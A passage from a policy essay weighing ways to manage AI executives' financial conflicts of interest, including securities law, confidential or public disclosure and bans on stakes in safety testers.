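One option is to rely on securities law once the developers list their shares. Securities law already has experienced regulators, established case law and investors who can sue over false statements. A separate system for AI might duplicate much of this and create room for mistakes. Anthropic, SpaceX and the parents of the other large American developers are already listed, and OpenAI may join them in 2027. Ten states have asked the SEC to apply "especially stringent scrutiny" to OpenAI's filings, according to the West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI*. They argue that investors, including public pension funds, need complete disclosure to judge the stock.

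The states' argument is sound for investors, and closer scrutiny of a prospectus would probably expose more of Altman's commercial conflicts. But a decision about releasing a model is not a related-party transaction, and closer SEC review of the filings would not make it one. A developer could also stay private for years while it trained dangerous models. The value of this option therefore depends on how much of the safety problem investors are likely to care about.

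Confidential disclosure to disinterested directors lets them take a matter away from a conflicted person before a decision is made, while regulators or journalists would usually learn of the conflict later. Executives may also be more candid if their finances won't become public, and a board can discuss a secret model or an unsigned contract without revealing it to competitors. OpenAI already uses a version of this system, and its agreement with California requires "robust" conflict policies.

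Whether a disclosure rule works depends on the directors. OpenAI's board had the power to dismiss Altman in 2023 but could not make the dismissal last. A policy that set out in advance when someone must recuse themselves would strengthen a board's position, because directors would not have to accuse a powerful colleague of bias each time. Publishing the policy, but not anyone's holdings, would let outsiders judge whether it was strict enough while largely preserving executives' privacy.

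A regulator could instead receive the holdings in confidence. Many less senior federal employees already file a confidential form, OGE Form 450, which ethics officials review. A regulator could compare several developers and might notice a pattern that no single board could see, such as executives at three of them investing in the same testing firm. In New York, the office that will receive developers' risk summaries could also compare those summaries with the decision-makers' holdings.

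A regulator might collect the forms and never use them. Confidential reports of drug companies' payments to doctors appear to have had little effect, and an office with a small staff might focus on incidents instead of reviewing forms. The regulator would need the power to ask for records, require recusal or order a second opinion. Federal legislation could extend such a system to private companies. The House Oversight Committee has written that its inquiry will inform "potential legislative actions to address conflicts of interest" in nonprofits and startups, though it has not endorsed a particular kind of filing.

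A public register would let outsiders see executives' interests even if the board and the regulator were inattentive. People whom an AI system might harm usually have no seat on the developer's board and own few of its shares, so a register may be their only way to learn about those interests. It would also hold all executives to the same standard. Journalists and a hostile lawyer uncovered many of Altman's holdings, but few other executives have faced a trial or an investigation of that kind.

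In June 2025, two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published The OpenAI Files, a collection of documents and criticism that shows what outsiders can do with scattered records. Fortune (2025) reported that it raises concerns about OpenAI's governance and its leaders' integrity, and calls for reforms to ensure ethical leadership and public accountability. Its principles for companies developing very advanced AI include transparency from leaders, external oversight and clear consequences for misconduct. Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025) calls OpenAI "an unaccountable Big Tech giant", so its publishers are plainly campaigners, but they have a good case that outsiders should be able to check claims about a leader's interests.

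Those principles favor a public register over a purely confidential one, but a legislature would still have to decide whom to cover and what to publish. The public would also learn less from a register about a particular decision than directors would, because readers might not know that the developer was discussing a pause or negotiating with a startup. This would matter less if the company later published its statements about individual decisions.

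Finally, a law or company policy could ban certain holdings. The case for a ban is strongest for shares in the companies that test a developer's models for safety. An executive can easily invest elsewhere, and a developer gains no obvious benefit from having its chief executive own part of its tester. If the executive only discloses the shares, the tester's staff still know that one of their owners runs the company they are judging. The US government already has similar bans, such as the one that bars many Food and Drug Administration employees from owning shares in drug companies.

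Several proposals come close to a ban on executives' stakes in testers. The FRONTIER Act would prohibit financial interests between a developer and its auditor. OpenAI supports the bill's independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, praised the bill's "strong auditing provisions" in a statement on Capitol Releases. Brundage et al. and Kalkar et al. have also proposed limits on auditors' shares in developers. Supporting these measures doesn't commit anyone to banning executives' personal stakes in testers, but the reason for such a ban is the same.

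A ban on holdings in suppliers would be much harder to justify and carry out. AI developers buy from chip makers, power companies, banks and software firms, so a broad ban could bar executives and board members from owning a large part of the stock market. It might also exclude people from these roles whose investments reflect useful knowledge of those industries. A narrower ban could cover only large private stakes in firms that depend on the developer's business, and give people several years to sell them.

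Divestment would be difficult for someone in Altman's position. Selling a third of Helion quickly could depress its price, and buyers might wonder whether OpenAI would stay interested in the company once he had sold. A blind trust, in which someone else manages the assets without telling the owner what they are, would not help at first, because he would know that it started with Helion shares. Federal officials who must sell their holdings can often postpone the tax on their gains, but company executives generally cannot. Congress could extend that benefit to executives, but this would give some very rich people a tax advantage in return for removing their conflicts.
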